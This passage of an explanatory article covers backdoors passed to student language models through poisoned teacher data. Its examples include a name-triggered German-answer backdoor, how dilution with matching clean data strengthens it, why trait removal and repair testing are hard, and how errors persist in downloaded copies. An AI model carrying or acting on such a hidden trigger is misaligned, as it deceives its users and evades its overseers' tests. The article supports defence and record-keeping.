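Here *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned data except for the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to associate the trait with the request and with the name, respectively. For illustration, if *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and there are 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples.

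The formula also explains why the kind of clean data matters. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the student never answered in German. When they replaced half of the lists, the backdoor was weaker but still present. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the backdoor in all nine settings tested.

The warning is narrower than the title suggests. It doesn't undermine the case for keeping human text to prevent model collapse, and a poison without a trigger may well weaken when diluted. The experiments used small models, and most used the same name as the trigger. But a developer who tests a purchased dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with similar data from elsewhere, so the final mixture needs its own tests.

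A tag or distinctive template in one teacher's examples can become the trigger for behaviour the student model learns from them, which makes it harder to record where each example came from. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data, though they haven't tested this. A developer can keep the records in a separate file.

A Gemma student acquired the German backdoor under full fine-tuning as well as with adapters, so a backdoor can pass to a student without an adapter. In most of the fully fine-tuned runs, though, the German answers disappeared as training continued.

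### Withdrawing a verdict and removing a trait

A vendor can withdraw a false detection within hours, as Microsoft did, by deleting one entry and sending out an update. Vendors that copied the detection have to correct it separately, and customers have to restore any files their product deleted. Anyone can check whether a correction worked by scanning the file again.

A developer can't remove a learned trait by deleting an entry. If the developer trained the trait into a separate adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly but also discards everything useful the adapter learned. If the trait came from fine-tuning all the weights, the developer can return to a copy saved before that stage, remove the suspect data and repeat the training. If it came from pretraining, the developer may have to pay most of the model's cost again. Each option depends on knowing which data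 to leave out, which is the best practical argument for keeping records.

Further training requires fewer resources but is less certain to work. Earlier research summarised by Clarke and colleagues found that training on helpful, harmless data suppressed bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Egan and colleagues avoid repeating the training by subtracting a direction, but so far they have shown this only for animal preferences.

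Checking the repair is also harder, because a tester can ask a model thousands of questions without using the word that triggers a backdoor. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, a test that used every name except Michael would have missed the backdoor.

Errors in language models, too, can persist in copies after the original is corrected. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user at once, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Correcting a model also doesn't correct other models trained on its outputs. Their developers would have to learn of the fault, find out whether their own models had inherited it, and pay for the retraining.
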